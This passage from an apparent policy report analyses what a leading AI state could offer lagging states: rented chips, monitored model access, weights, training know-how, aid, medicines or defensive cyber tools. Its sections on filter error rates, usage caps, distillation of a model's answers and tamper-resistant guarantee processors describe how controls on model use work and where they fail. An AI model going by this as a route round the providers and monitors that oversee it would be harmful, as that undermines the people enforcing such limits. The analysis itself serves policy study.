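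Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot easily remove chips from a building in another country, so it threatens to withhold future shipments. It now also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempts American companies that operate there.

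A cluster of 750 chips is useful for research and for running finished models, but too small for the largest training runs. If the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed, together they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. A company could rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites, but training one large model across them would be much harder than running many small jobs.

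### What rented chips have done for Moonshot

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, shows how much a developer can build on machines it does not own. It usually releases a major model about every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

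If each major release takes a fixed amount of computing, this estimate suggests how much of Moonshot's compute is abroad. Suppose the overseas share is s. Losing it leaves a fraction 1 − s of the total, so the time between releases is divided by 1 − s:

new interval = old interval/(1 − s)

The interval doubles if s is a half, so at least half of Moonshot's computing power would be overseas. This inference is rough because the company could respond to a cut-off by training smaller models or finding methods that need less computing power.

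Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International. In late November, the B300, one of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, rented for $7.19 an hour. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 of them for a year, well above the new threshold.

Renting out computing power lets the leader control how fast the laggard progresses, because the provider can cut off access within hours. But the leader cannot take back models the laggard has already built, since the renter can copy a finished model's weights home before the lease ends. If the United States had cut Moonshot off after two years of renting, it would have slowed the company's next model, but the company would have kept the four it had probably released by then.

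The evidence comes from anonymous sources, and two American measures are slowing Chinese companies at once. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has missed its planned November release of its next flagship model. One of The Business Times' sources attributes part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation. The new rule on rented chips could push the release into 2027.

Efficient design can make up for some of a lack of compute. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. A leader that limits a laggard's compute should expect the limit to become less effective as such methods spread.

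### Chips that enforce the terms of a deal

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the terms of a deal into the hardware. They would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the chip and the outside world. This processor can read all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. It can also encrypt data and sign statements about what the chip has done, using a secret key. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the key and could also destroy the chip.

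The guarantee processor could check roughly where the chip is and how much computing went into a model. To limit training, the processors in a data centre would add up the operations they had performed on the same model. Once the total reached an agreed cap, they would stop unless they had a valid licence. They could also prove to another government that a model had stayed under the cap, without revealing the exact total or the training method.

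A model could also be tied to approved devices. The guarantee processor would encrypt the weights before they left the machine that trained the model, and only the approved devices would hold the decryption keys. The leader could ship these devices to another state, which would install them in its own building and use the model in private. The recipient could not copy or alter the model, or remove its safeguards.

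Petrie and colleagues call this "irrevocable private black box access" and suggest it could reassure states that fear a leader's growing advantage. Whether the access is irrevocable depends on who controls the software. They also suggest that the guarantee processor should shut the chip down unless it receives regular updates, perhaps every three months. If the leader alone could approve updates, it could end the recipient's access by withholding one. The two states would have to share control, or agree in advance on uses that no later update could block.

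A recipient that fears being cut off would find lasting, private use of a model very attractive. The leader, however, would give up two of its main protections, monitoring that use and being able to stop it. The hardware would prevent the recipient from turning the model into a more capable one, but Petrie and colleagues accept that it could not distinguish a search for software flaws to repair from a search for flaws to exploit. A leader should therefore provide only a model whose full abilities it can accept the recipient having.

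### Can rivals trust the hardware?

A state that received American guarantee processors might also fear that they had a hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie recall long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one made by each side, and locking the device if the processors' outputs differ. In their example, this would raise the cost of the security from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

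Inspectors would also take a random sample of finished devices apart. If they test a fraction p of all devices and n devices have been compromised, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance falls to about 10 per cent for 100 compromised devices and 0.1 per cent for one.

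Sampling works much better against a secret training programme, which needs many machines, than against the theft of a model, which Aarne and Petrie note may require compromising only one device. A leader that sends its model to another state on these machines therefore relies almost entirely on the enclosure, which the recipient's engineers could attack for years in their own laboratories.

### What exists so far

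Companies already sold some of the components when Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025. One was "confidential computing", in which the hardware encrypts data while processing it and can prove which software it is running. Nvidia's version did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, though the company had suggested its next generation would.

The full system did not exist. Petrie and colleagues recommended research on how to verify the amount of computing used in training, and on seals and cameras that would reveal tampering with chips already in use. They thought that enclosures able to resist tampering by a state, and methods for checking complex claims, could take several years to develop. They described tests of a model's abilities that its developer could not cheat as "a very difficult open problem".

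They expected American export controls to create much of the demand for this technology. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, many foreign data centres running the most advanced American models would have had to protect the weights strictly from 2026. The United States never enforced the rule and formally withdrew most of it, including its controls on weights, in November 2026. Companies still want to protect their models from theft, but that gives them little reason to build hardware that a rival government would trust.

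### Dependence, diversion and seizure

The main argument that sharing compute is safe enough is that the recipient comes to depend on the supplier. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both built their AI plans around Nvidia, and *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes how trouble at the company threatens those plans. A state that needs new American chips every year has good reason to keep its promises. It may also be less inclined to build its own chip industry.

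Suppose a host government seizes a foreign data centre and can no longer buy parts or new chips. If a tenth of its chips fail each year and new chips double in speed every two years, after one year the seized data centre is worth about 64 per cent as much as a new one of the same size, and after four years about 16 per cent. Seizure would therefore be a poor way to stay near the frontier for long. It would be much more tempting to a state that expected a war soon, or that needed only a few months to finish training an important model.

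Diversion is harder to deter, because the supplier may never learn of it. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times. An arrangement like this puts another company between the supplier and the real user. The News International reports that Nvidia responded to the new controls by stopping server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. This also affects customers who have diverted nothing.

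Suppliers can become dependent too. The price of renting a B300 chip fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, and data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The UAE has over $1 trillion invested in the United States, according to Freifeld. If cutting off access would also hurt the leader's own companies, the recipient may doubt that the leader will do it.

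Dependence is a reasonable safeguard with a country like the UAE, which is friendly to the United States and cannot make advanced chips. It is much weaker with China, which has its own chipmakers and developers that can use even a short lease to train a model they keep afterward. A leading state could still rent a rival small amounts of compute, roughly what the November rule allows without a licence, but that would be little compensation for giving up a frontier programme.

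## Can a state be given the use of a model without the ability to build one?

A state that gets access to a finished model receives only answers, because the model stays on the provider's machines, whereas a state that rents chips can train any model it likes on them. Access is the least a leader can give. The leader could also hand over the model's weights or teach the lagging state to build its own models.

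| | What the recipient can do | What the leader can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored access | Use the model within the provider's limits | All future use, but not the answers it has already given |
| Access to an older or narrower model | The same, with fewer abilities | The same |
| Model weights | Run the model in private, alter it, copy it and pass it on | Nothing, unless special hardware locks the model |
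| Know-how | Build new models, given enough chips and data | Only the lessons it has not yet taught |

### How a provider can limit access

A provider that runs the model itself can control what a state receives much more finely than a seller of chips can. It decides which generation to offer, perhaps one to three behind its best, and whether to offer a general model or one for a single field such as health care. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and filter both questions and answers. It can slow the model down or cap the number of copies that run at once. Its staff can monitor requests as they arrive, audit the records occasionally, or do almost no checking. The provider also chooses how much to reveal about the model's design and training, and it can end access at any time.

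Caps on a model's speed and number of copies work best against uses that need a lot of the model's time. AI research is the main one, because a lagging state trying to catch up would want thousands of copies running experiments for months. A cap high enough to give every ministry a competent assistant could still be far too low for that. Caps do much less to prevent uses that require only one answer, such as finding out why a missile's guidance software keeps failing.

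Filters have to find a few harmful requests among many ordinary ones. Suppose a government's staff send a million requests a day, a hundred of them harmful, and the filter stops 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it would stop 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, and five harmful ones would get through. Fewer than one in a hundred of the stopped requests would be harmful, so the provider's staff would have a hard time telling whether the recipient was breaking the deal.

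If the filter wrongly stopped only one harmless request in 10,000, about half of the stopped requests would be harmful, and the staff could investigate them all. Such a low error rate is realistic only where harmful requests look different from ordinary ones, and in cyber operations they often don't.

The provider can set different limits for different recipients. A close ally might get the current model with an occasional audit, while a rival gets last year's model with a low usage cap and constant monitoring. These limits make access safer for the leader to grant but less valuable to the recipient, which is supposed to give something up in return.

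### Who got the strongest cyber models in 2026

In the spring of 2026, AI companies made most decisions about which foreign governments could use the strongest cyber models. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had access to Mythos, as did the companies and organisations Anthropic had chosen. In April, the institute published an evaluation of Mythos in simulated attacks.

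Chatham House reports that by early June, Anthropic had also offered Mythos to the European Union after talks. Anthropic had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and offered "trusted access" to security specialists whose identity it had checked. Most other governments and central banks had no access to either model.

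Giving a state a briefing is very different from giving it an account on the model. A central bank can learn from a briefing what kind of attack to expect, but the briefing doesn't help it find vulnerabilities in its own systems or anyone else's. Briefings are therefore a low-risk way for a leader that fears misuse to include states it doesn't fully trust.

Gowa's argument implies that the United States would welcome better cyber defences in allied countries. Washington's order in June to cut off every foreign user of Mythos, including allies, doesn't fit well with that, but the government later lifted the order, so it is weak evidence of a settled policy. In an executive order signed at the start of June, the government also asked developers to voluntarily let American agencies test each new model for 30 days before release, which would give the agencies access before anyone abroad.

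Chatham House expects that some of the countries left out could offer AI companies public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access. If so, monitored access is a strong incentive for states without a frontier programme, but it is much less clear that it would be enough to persuade a state with a programme to give it up.

### What the answers give away

Through distillation, a developer can train a weaker model on many of a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's provider can close a customer's account, but it can't take back the answers the customer already has, so access is less revocable than it looks.

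To see how much less, put the leader's model at 100 on some scale and the laggard's own model at 60. While the deal lasts, the laggard has the use of a model that is 40 points better than its own. If distillation lets it close a share d of that gap, then after a cut-off its own model scores

60 + 40d

If d is 0.5, the laggard keeps a model that scores 80, and the leader can take back only 20 of the 40 points. If d is 0.1, the leader can take back 36.

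The United States and China disagree about how large this effect has been. In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, and alleged that the Chinese government probably knew. In their view, distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

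American officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The regulators replied that distillation is a normal way to build AI models. They showed some willingness to act against cases that involved stealing intellectual property, but made no specific promises. This account comes from a November Reuters report, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is legal and common in other countries too, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

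A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disputed this, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since American officials want support for tighter controls and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

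The number of tokens a state receives isn't enough to show whether it could use them to build a model. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 15 trillion that Dennis and colleagues give for some of the largest known training sets, but a good solution to a hard problem can teach a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text. For a project in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected only about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model.

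The timing gives some support to the Chinese side. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, less than two months after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the first public model to reach the same overall score. A company that could only copy would have had very little time to collect Fable's answers and train on them. Moonshot may still have relied heavily on answers from older American models to train Kimi, so the timing counts only against the strongest version of the American claim.

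Distillation also has limits, so a laggard that mostly relies on it will find it hard to overtake the leader. According to Reuters, it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

Training on a model's outputs can, however, transfer selected skills, and the lagging state chooses which. In August Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). They did so without any agreement between the US and Chinese governments. A formal offer of access would increase this transfer only if it gave Chinese developers a better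 model, or more use of one, than they already have.

### Can the dangerous abilities be left out?

A leader could try to offer a model that is good at everything except what could hurt the leader. Moonshot attempted something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the score on a test of hacking ability fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above the previous model's 33 per cent.

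Leaving out the material reduced the new model's lead over its predecessor at hacking from 57.5 points to 48, which undid about a sixth of the improvement. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but that would make little difference to a state with many targets to choose from.

This is probably because breaking into software mostly requires understanding it. A model that can read a large program, work out what it does and test its own ideas already has most of the necessary skills, and it learned them from ordinary programming. Moonshot probably couldn't have lowered the score much further without making the model worse at programming, which few customers want.

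This is one company's result on one test. Removing material from the training data may work better for abilities that depend on specialised facts, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, because a model can't easily infer facts it wasn't trained on. It may also work better combined with filters, but a filter stays in place only while the provider runs the model. A state that holds the weights can train the model further, including on the subjects the developer left out.

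Building a narrow model from the start is safer than narrowing a general one. A system trained only on medical scans never learned to program, so it has no hacking ability to remove. Narrow models are also easier to test before handover, since there are fewer things they might be able to do. But as compensation, each one covers only a small part of what a laggard would expect to gain from its own frontier programme.

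### What the weights add

A state that has the weights can run the model on its own machines, without filters, usage caps or anyone reading its requests. It can also retrain the model for its own purposes and distil it as thoroughly as it likes. All of this takes chips, so a state with few of them may get less from the weights than from an account with a high usage cap.

A developer can share a model's weights without sharing how it made them. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, where the developer also publishes the training data and code so that others can reproduce the model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included its full data recipe. A state that receives only the weights can therefore use and improve the model but may be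 unable to build the next one.

A state that is given a model may still be able to improve it a great deal. Developers train a language model in two main stages. It learns to predict text in pretraining, then learns to solve problems and carry out tasks in reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models on both stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of overall capability and o1 scored 142.5, according to the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's later GPT-4.5 was clearly better than either at predicting text but scored only 137.

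A model's score at handover is a poor guide to how well it will eventually perform for the recipient. If a leader gives a laggard the weights of an old model, and the laggard already has good methods for the second stage, the old model may soon perform like a newer one.

### When an old model adds nothing

It may be safe for a leading state to give away the weights of a model it has already replaced, but often because the recipient could download something just as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Fable 5.1. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other well-known open-weight models were 71 to 130 days behind when their weights were released. Mozilla estimates a lag of about four and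 a half months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

At these rates, a closed model that is six months old gives the recipient almost no added capability. Its advantage over open models is roughly their lag behind the best closed models minus its own age, so once it is older than that lag, the recipient can do better without the leader's help.

Open-weight models are further behind the closed frontier in hacking than in general ability, and hacking is what leading states worry about most. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares open-weight models on an index of cyber abilities. The best, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months before. A leading state that handed over a five-month-old model would therefore give the recipient nothing new in general ability, but a month or two's advantage over public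 models in hacking. The model would be nearly worthless to a ministry of health but still useful to a cyber command. A model given to another state should be old enough that public models match even its most dangerous ability.

Comparisons between public models can also make the leader's advantage look smaller than it is. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic has three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the newest is well ahead of Fable 5.2, its best public model. A leader in this position could offer a laggard monitored access to an unreleased model, which the laggard could not get elsewhere, or give away its public models at little loss to itself.

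An old model is a particularly weak offer to China, whose companies build the best open-weight models. It could still appeal to a state with no AI industry if the leader also ran the model for that state. Such a state can download an open-weight model like Kimi for free, but it would need chips and engineers to serve the model to millions of people.

### What a training recipe is worth in chips

Know-how gives a state the ability to build models, and recent evidence suggests it matters more than most governments have assumed. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and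 not only from more compute, though compute remains an important foundation of AI research.

The usual measure of such progress is how much less computation a developer needs to reach the same capability, as Epoch AI explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train with today's methods would take 6 × 10^26 with year-old methods and 3.6 × 10^27 with two-year-old methods.

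The value of an old recipe then depends on how far behind the recipient is. If its own methods trail the leader's by g years and the recipe is a years old, the recipe multiplies the value of the recipient's chips by

6^(g − a)

as long as g is larger than a. Otherwise it teaches the recipient nothing.

| Recipient's methods trail by | Current recipe | One-year-old recipe | Two-year-old recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
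| One year | 6 times | No gain | No gain |
| Two years | 36 times | 6 times | No gain |
| Three years | 216 times | 36 times | 6 times |

Even the sixfold gains in this table are far larger than the gain from any likely payment in chips. If the United States gave China five percentage points of the world's AI compute, China's share would rise from 15 to 20 per cent, a gain of a third. If China's methods were a year behind and the United States taught it the current ones, China could do as much with its 15 per cent as it could with 90 per cent using the old methods. To match that with hardware, the United States would have to give China all of its own 75 per cent.

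Know-how also undermines limits on compute. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on about 750 chips, the threshold in the American rule on remote access. With methods six times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 21 months. Another year of progress at that rate would cut the time to three and a half months.

### Who would gain most from it

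These multipliers rest on the assumption that a better method helps every developer equally, which may be wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with older and newer methods to see where the gains came from. At small scales they could account for a less than 100-fold improvement, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023.

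Most of the difference came from methods that help more as the training run grows. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth of the computation of an older design to reach an easy target and only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this effect with invented numbers, in which one method saves a tenth at 10^20 operations and gives a fourfold gain at 10^25.

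The largest model in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way to reach modern systems. But if they are right, a current recipe is worth much more to China than to a state with a few thousand chips, so the recipient best able to use the payment would again be the one the leader fears most.

The yearly rate is uncertain too. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts it about ten times higher for developers trying to reach a level others have already reached. A commenter objected that this estimate relies on models such as Grok 3 and some of the Llama series. Their developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost anyone who matched them later looked efficient. Sixfold seems the safer figure for catching up with a leader whose methods are efficient.

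China may also be much less than a year behind. If Moonshot used as much compute as Anthropic and trailed it by 93 days only because of its methods, the current recipe would help Moonshot about as much as having 1.6 times its chips. If Moonshot used less compute, as seems likely, its methods may already be nearly as good as Anthropic's, or distillation may have covered part of the difference. The lag behind unreleased models could be longer. At nine months, the recipe would be equivalent to 3.8 times Moonshot's chips, which is well short of six times but still more than any chip deal now under discussion would give China.

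AI companies act as if the information is very valuable. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, study how far AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

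Know-how is one of the least risky things to offer a state without large data centres, because multiplying very little computing power by six still leaves very little. The leader could offer such a state training courses and even complete recipes. The main danger would be that the recipient passed them on.

### Paying in yearly instalments

A leader can't take back methods it has already shared, but it can control when it shares new ones. It might promise to share its methods every year, once they are a year old, as long as the laggard keeps its side of the deal. The laggard would then always need six times as much computation as the leader to build an equally good model. If the leader stopped sharing and the laggard made no progress of its own, the factor would rise to 36 within a year. The arrangement would be partly revocable, because most of its value would lie in methods not yet shared.

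Sharing year-old recipes works less well with a lagging state that has strong researchers. They would improve on the last recipe they received, and the leader would have permanently shortened their route to the frontier. If they were never more than a few months behind, a year-old recipe would also be no use to them, and the leader would have to offer something newer and riskier.

Some proposals for international agreements would share algorithmic progress openly and rely on monitoring the large data centres that can make use of it. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) argues that Anthropic's figures weaken the case for this plan. If frontier models need less than 10^26 operations, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train dangerous ones. A commenter replied that the most dangerous abilities may take more than that. The commenter guessed that Anthropic's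 Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, in which case a similar model would still need 10^26 with methods three times as efficient.

An agreement that shares know-how has to keep lowering its limit on compute. If methods become six times more efficient each year, a cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year to hold models at the same level of capability. Anthropic has already moved in this direction on domestic rules. It once supported regulating models above 10^26 operations but has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, IT之家 reported. A lagging state that accepted such a deal would get better methods each year but be allowed less computing power for each model.

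## Would money, medicines or defensive tools serve instead?

A leading state could keep its chips, models and methods and share the income or products they generate. It could send a lagging state money or medicines, repair its software, or promise to defend the country. None of these lets the recipient build frontier models, but some can still strengthen its armed forces.

### Cash and the money it frees

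Money can buy AI capability only if someone will sell the inputs. If the United States paid China in dollars, American export controls would still keep China from buying Nvidia's best chips. But China could spend the money on its own chipmakers or on missiles.

Aid is fungible, meaning that aid for one purpose frees money for another, so requiring the recipient to spend the money on hospitals achieves less than it seems to. Suppose a government planned to spend 10 of its own money on hospitals. If the leader gives it 6 for hospitals, the government can cut its own contribution to 4, run the same hospitals and spend the 6 it saved on anything it likes. If the leader gives 15, the government can free at most the 10 it had planned to spend, and must spend the other 5 on extra health care. Conditions therefore work best when the payment is large compared with what the recipient would have spent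 on that purpose anyway.

Governments that receive aid do cut their own spending on what it funds. Tian and Lopes da Silva (2020), in *Military Spending and Official Development Assistance in Recipient States*, cite University of Washington research which found that governments cut their own health spending by 43 cents to $1.14 for each dollar of health aid. Kono and Montinola (2013), in *The Uses and Abuses of Foreign Aid*, give a figure of 57 cents for Uganda. AidData's *How does foreign aid change public spending in a country* has a lower estimate, reporting that aid crowded out about a quarter of public spending projects in the case it examined.

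To see whether the freed money reaches armies, Tian and Lopes da Silva compared yearly changes in aid and military spending in 93 recipient countries from 2008 to 2017, measuring both as shares of government spending. In low-income countries, a one-percentage-point rise in aid went with a 0.09-point rise in military spending, or about 9 cents per extra dollar of aid if total spending stays the same. These governments spent about 8 per cent of their budgets on their armed forces anyway, so they seem to have treated aid much like any other income. The figure was 22 cents in years of armed conflict, but war raises both the need for aid and the cost of the army. They found no such pattern in middle-income countries.

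A simple comparison can also mislead because donors react to what recipients do. They may cut aid to a government that is arming, or increase it for an ally at war. *Does Development Aid Increase Military Expenditure?* (Langlotz and Potrafke, 2019) therefore uses changes in aid that are unrelated to the recipient. Coalition governments with many parties tend to spend more, partly because each party wants money for its own projects, and some of the increase goes to foreign aid. When a donor's coalition became more fragmented, aid rose more for the countries that donor regularly helped than for those it helped only occasionally. The paper uses this difference to estimate the effect of aid on military spending in 124 countries from 1975 to 2012.

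They found that each extra dollar of aid raised military spending by 5 to 24 cents. But the overall effect was no longer statistically significant without Liberia, which in 1994, during a civil war, spent about 30 per cent of its economic output on its military and received aid worth 27 per cent of output. With Liberia excluded, the effect remained in countries that depended heavily on aid, and there was some sign of it in countries at war.

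Donor pressure may also limit how much aid leaks into military budgets. Collier (2006), in *War and military expenditure in developing countries and their consequences for development*, reported no such leakage and attributed this to donors' scrutiny. But Collier and Hoeffler (2007), in *Unintended Consequences*, concluded that aid does raise military spending and fuels regional arms races. Collier estimates that once neighbours respond to each other, a country and its neighbours may all raise their spending by about three times the initial increase, so a leader that pays one state could indirectly arm several.

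Aid can make it easier for a government to arm even if none of it reaches the army. David, Miningou and colleagues (2026) studied 33 countries in sub-Saharan Africa in *Military Spending and Crowding-Out Effects*. When governments raised military spending, health's share of the budget fell if aid was scarce but not if it was plentiful. Donors may have stepped in to protect hospitals, but governments still avoided having to choose between health and military spending.

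Most poor recipients would therefore convert little of a cash payment into arms. A deal passes Morrow's test if the leader can match the recipient's extra arms out of its own gain. If a recipient spends 9 cents of each dollar on arms, the deal fails only when the recipient gains more than about eleven times as much as the leader. A great power that feared the leader could spend a far larger share on arms, and aid data from poor countries cannot rule that out.

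### A share of the profits

The leader could also promise a share of what AI earns. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies commit to giving away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of world economic output. Dennis and colleagues also describe a fund in which a public body, or several governments together, would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally.

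A profit share pays the laggard most when the leader is furthest ahead. Suppose a laggard gives up its own programme for 5 per cent of the leader's AI profits, which are equally likely to be 100 or 1,900. It receives either 5 or 95. A fixed payment of 50 would cost the leader the same on average, but a laggard that fears giving up too much should prefer the share, because it pays 95 if AI turns out to be more valuable. The share also suits the leader, since a fixed payment of 50 would take half its profits if they were only 100.

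Owning part of the leader's industry also gives the laggard a reason not to damage it. A laggard with a 5 per cent stake would lose 50 if its sabotage destroyed 1,000 in profits. That loss would do little to deter a laggard that thinks its survival is threatened, but it could discourage lesser attacks.

Company law makes these schemes difficult. Directors who give profits to foreigners may breach their duties to shareholders. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and would have passed anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to abandon this structure to attract investors. A government could avoid the problem by buying shares at the market price with taxpayers' money. It would probably choose shares without voting rights, since voting shares would give the recipient some control over the company.

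### Medicines and other finished products

The leader can give away medicines that AI designed, such as a malaria drug, without giving away the model, which might also help design toxins.

Gifts of medicine can still free up money for the military. If a dollar's worth of medicine lets a government cut its own health spending by 57 cents, and it spends 8 per cent of its budget on its armed forces, about 5 cents may reach the military. A treatment for a disease the government had never paid to treat would free up almost nothing. Such treatments are therefore the safest medicines for the leader to give, though the recipient's finance ministry may prefer a cheaper supply of what it already buys.

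Dennis and colleagues suggest paying for such products with prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before anyone has developed it. The same methods could pay for narrow AI applications in health care, farming and public services. But unlike a finished drug, this software needs devices and an internet connection, and about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access.

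### When a defensive tool is also a weapon

A tool that finds flaws in one's own software also finds them in other people's. The first partners to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June 2026 (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). A few Indian organisations then received access too (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*). The same month, a US official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems during a government test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). The test was authorised, but a foreign intelligence service would want the same ability.

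The leader can help a recipient defend itself without giving it a tool it could use to attack. The leader would keep the model, run it on the recipient's software and send back corrected versions. The recipient would have to show the leader its code, which an ally might accept for its hospitals but a rival would not for its military networks.

If the recipient needs a tool to search its own software for flaws, it matters where the tool runs, because many of the flaws will be in common programs that the leader also uses. When the tool runs on the provider's machines, the provider sees the flaws too and can have them repaired everywhere, which makes them useless for attack. A recipient that runs the tool privately can repair its own computers and keep the flaws secret to use against others.

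Shared repairs are unusual because the leader can gain from providing them. Suppose they are worth 3 to the leader, whose own systems become safer, and 5 to the laggard. By Grieco's formula, the leader gains 3 − 2k, so it accepts unless k is above 1.5. Giving the laggard 5 in cash would cost the leader 5 + 10k.

Repairs also last, while access to a tool can end at any time. In June 2026, even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*), but software that partners had already repaired stayed repaired.

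### Shields that make attack safer

Missile defences and vaccines can protect an attacker from the consequences of its attack, even though they do not help it find targets. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, a laggard with a 60 per cent chance of winning a war kept the peace because it expected to lose 15 units in the fighting and end up with 45, less than the 50 it already held. If the leader gives it a missile defence that cuts those losses to 5, it expects to end up with 55 and has reason to attack.

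At even odds, the same shield would not tempt the laggard to attack, because an attack would bring it 50 minus its losses, always less than the 50 it already holds. Shields are therefore fairly safe to give to a state that could not expect to win a war, and most dangerous to give to a strong rival. Shields also weaken the leader's threats. If the United States relies on its missiles to deter a rival, giving that rival a good missile defence shifts the balance of power even if the rival never intends to attack.

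Biological defence raises a similar problem, because a state that alone has a vaccine against a pathogen could release that pathogen with less danger to its own people. If every country has the vaccine, that advantage disappears. The leader can therefore make biological defences safer by sharing them widely, along with general measures such as air filtration, which also protect against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents.

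### Protection and votes

A security guarantee is a promise to defend the recipient if someone attacks it. The recipient gets protection, but the leader keeps the weapons and decides how to use them. Langlotz and Potrafke point out that a country may even keep its military small if it expects an allied donor to protect it.

The guarantee costs the leader little unless someone attacks the recipient. If the chance of an attack is 1 per cent each year and the leader would spend 500 on defending the recipient, the expected cost is 5 a year. If the promise deters attackers and cuts the chance to 0.2 per cent, the expected cost falls to 1. If the recipient feels safe enough to provoke its neighbours and the chance rises to 2 per cent, the expected cost doubles to 10.

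Security guarantees suit allies that fear a third state. The United States could not usefully promise to protect China from the United States, but it could promise not to build certain offensive systems. That promise would somewhat limit US freedom of action, and China would need a way to check that the United States was keeping it.

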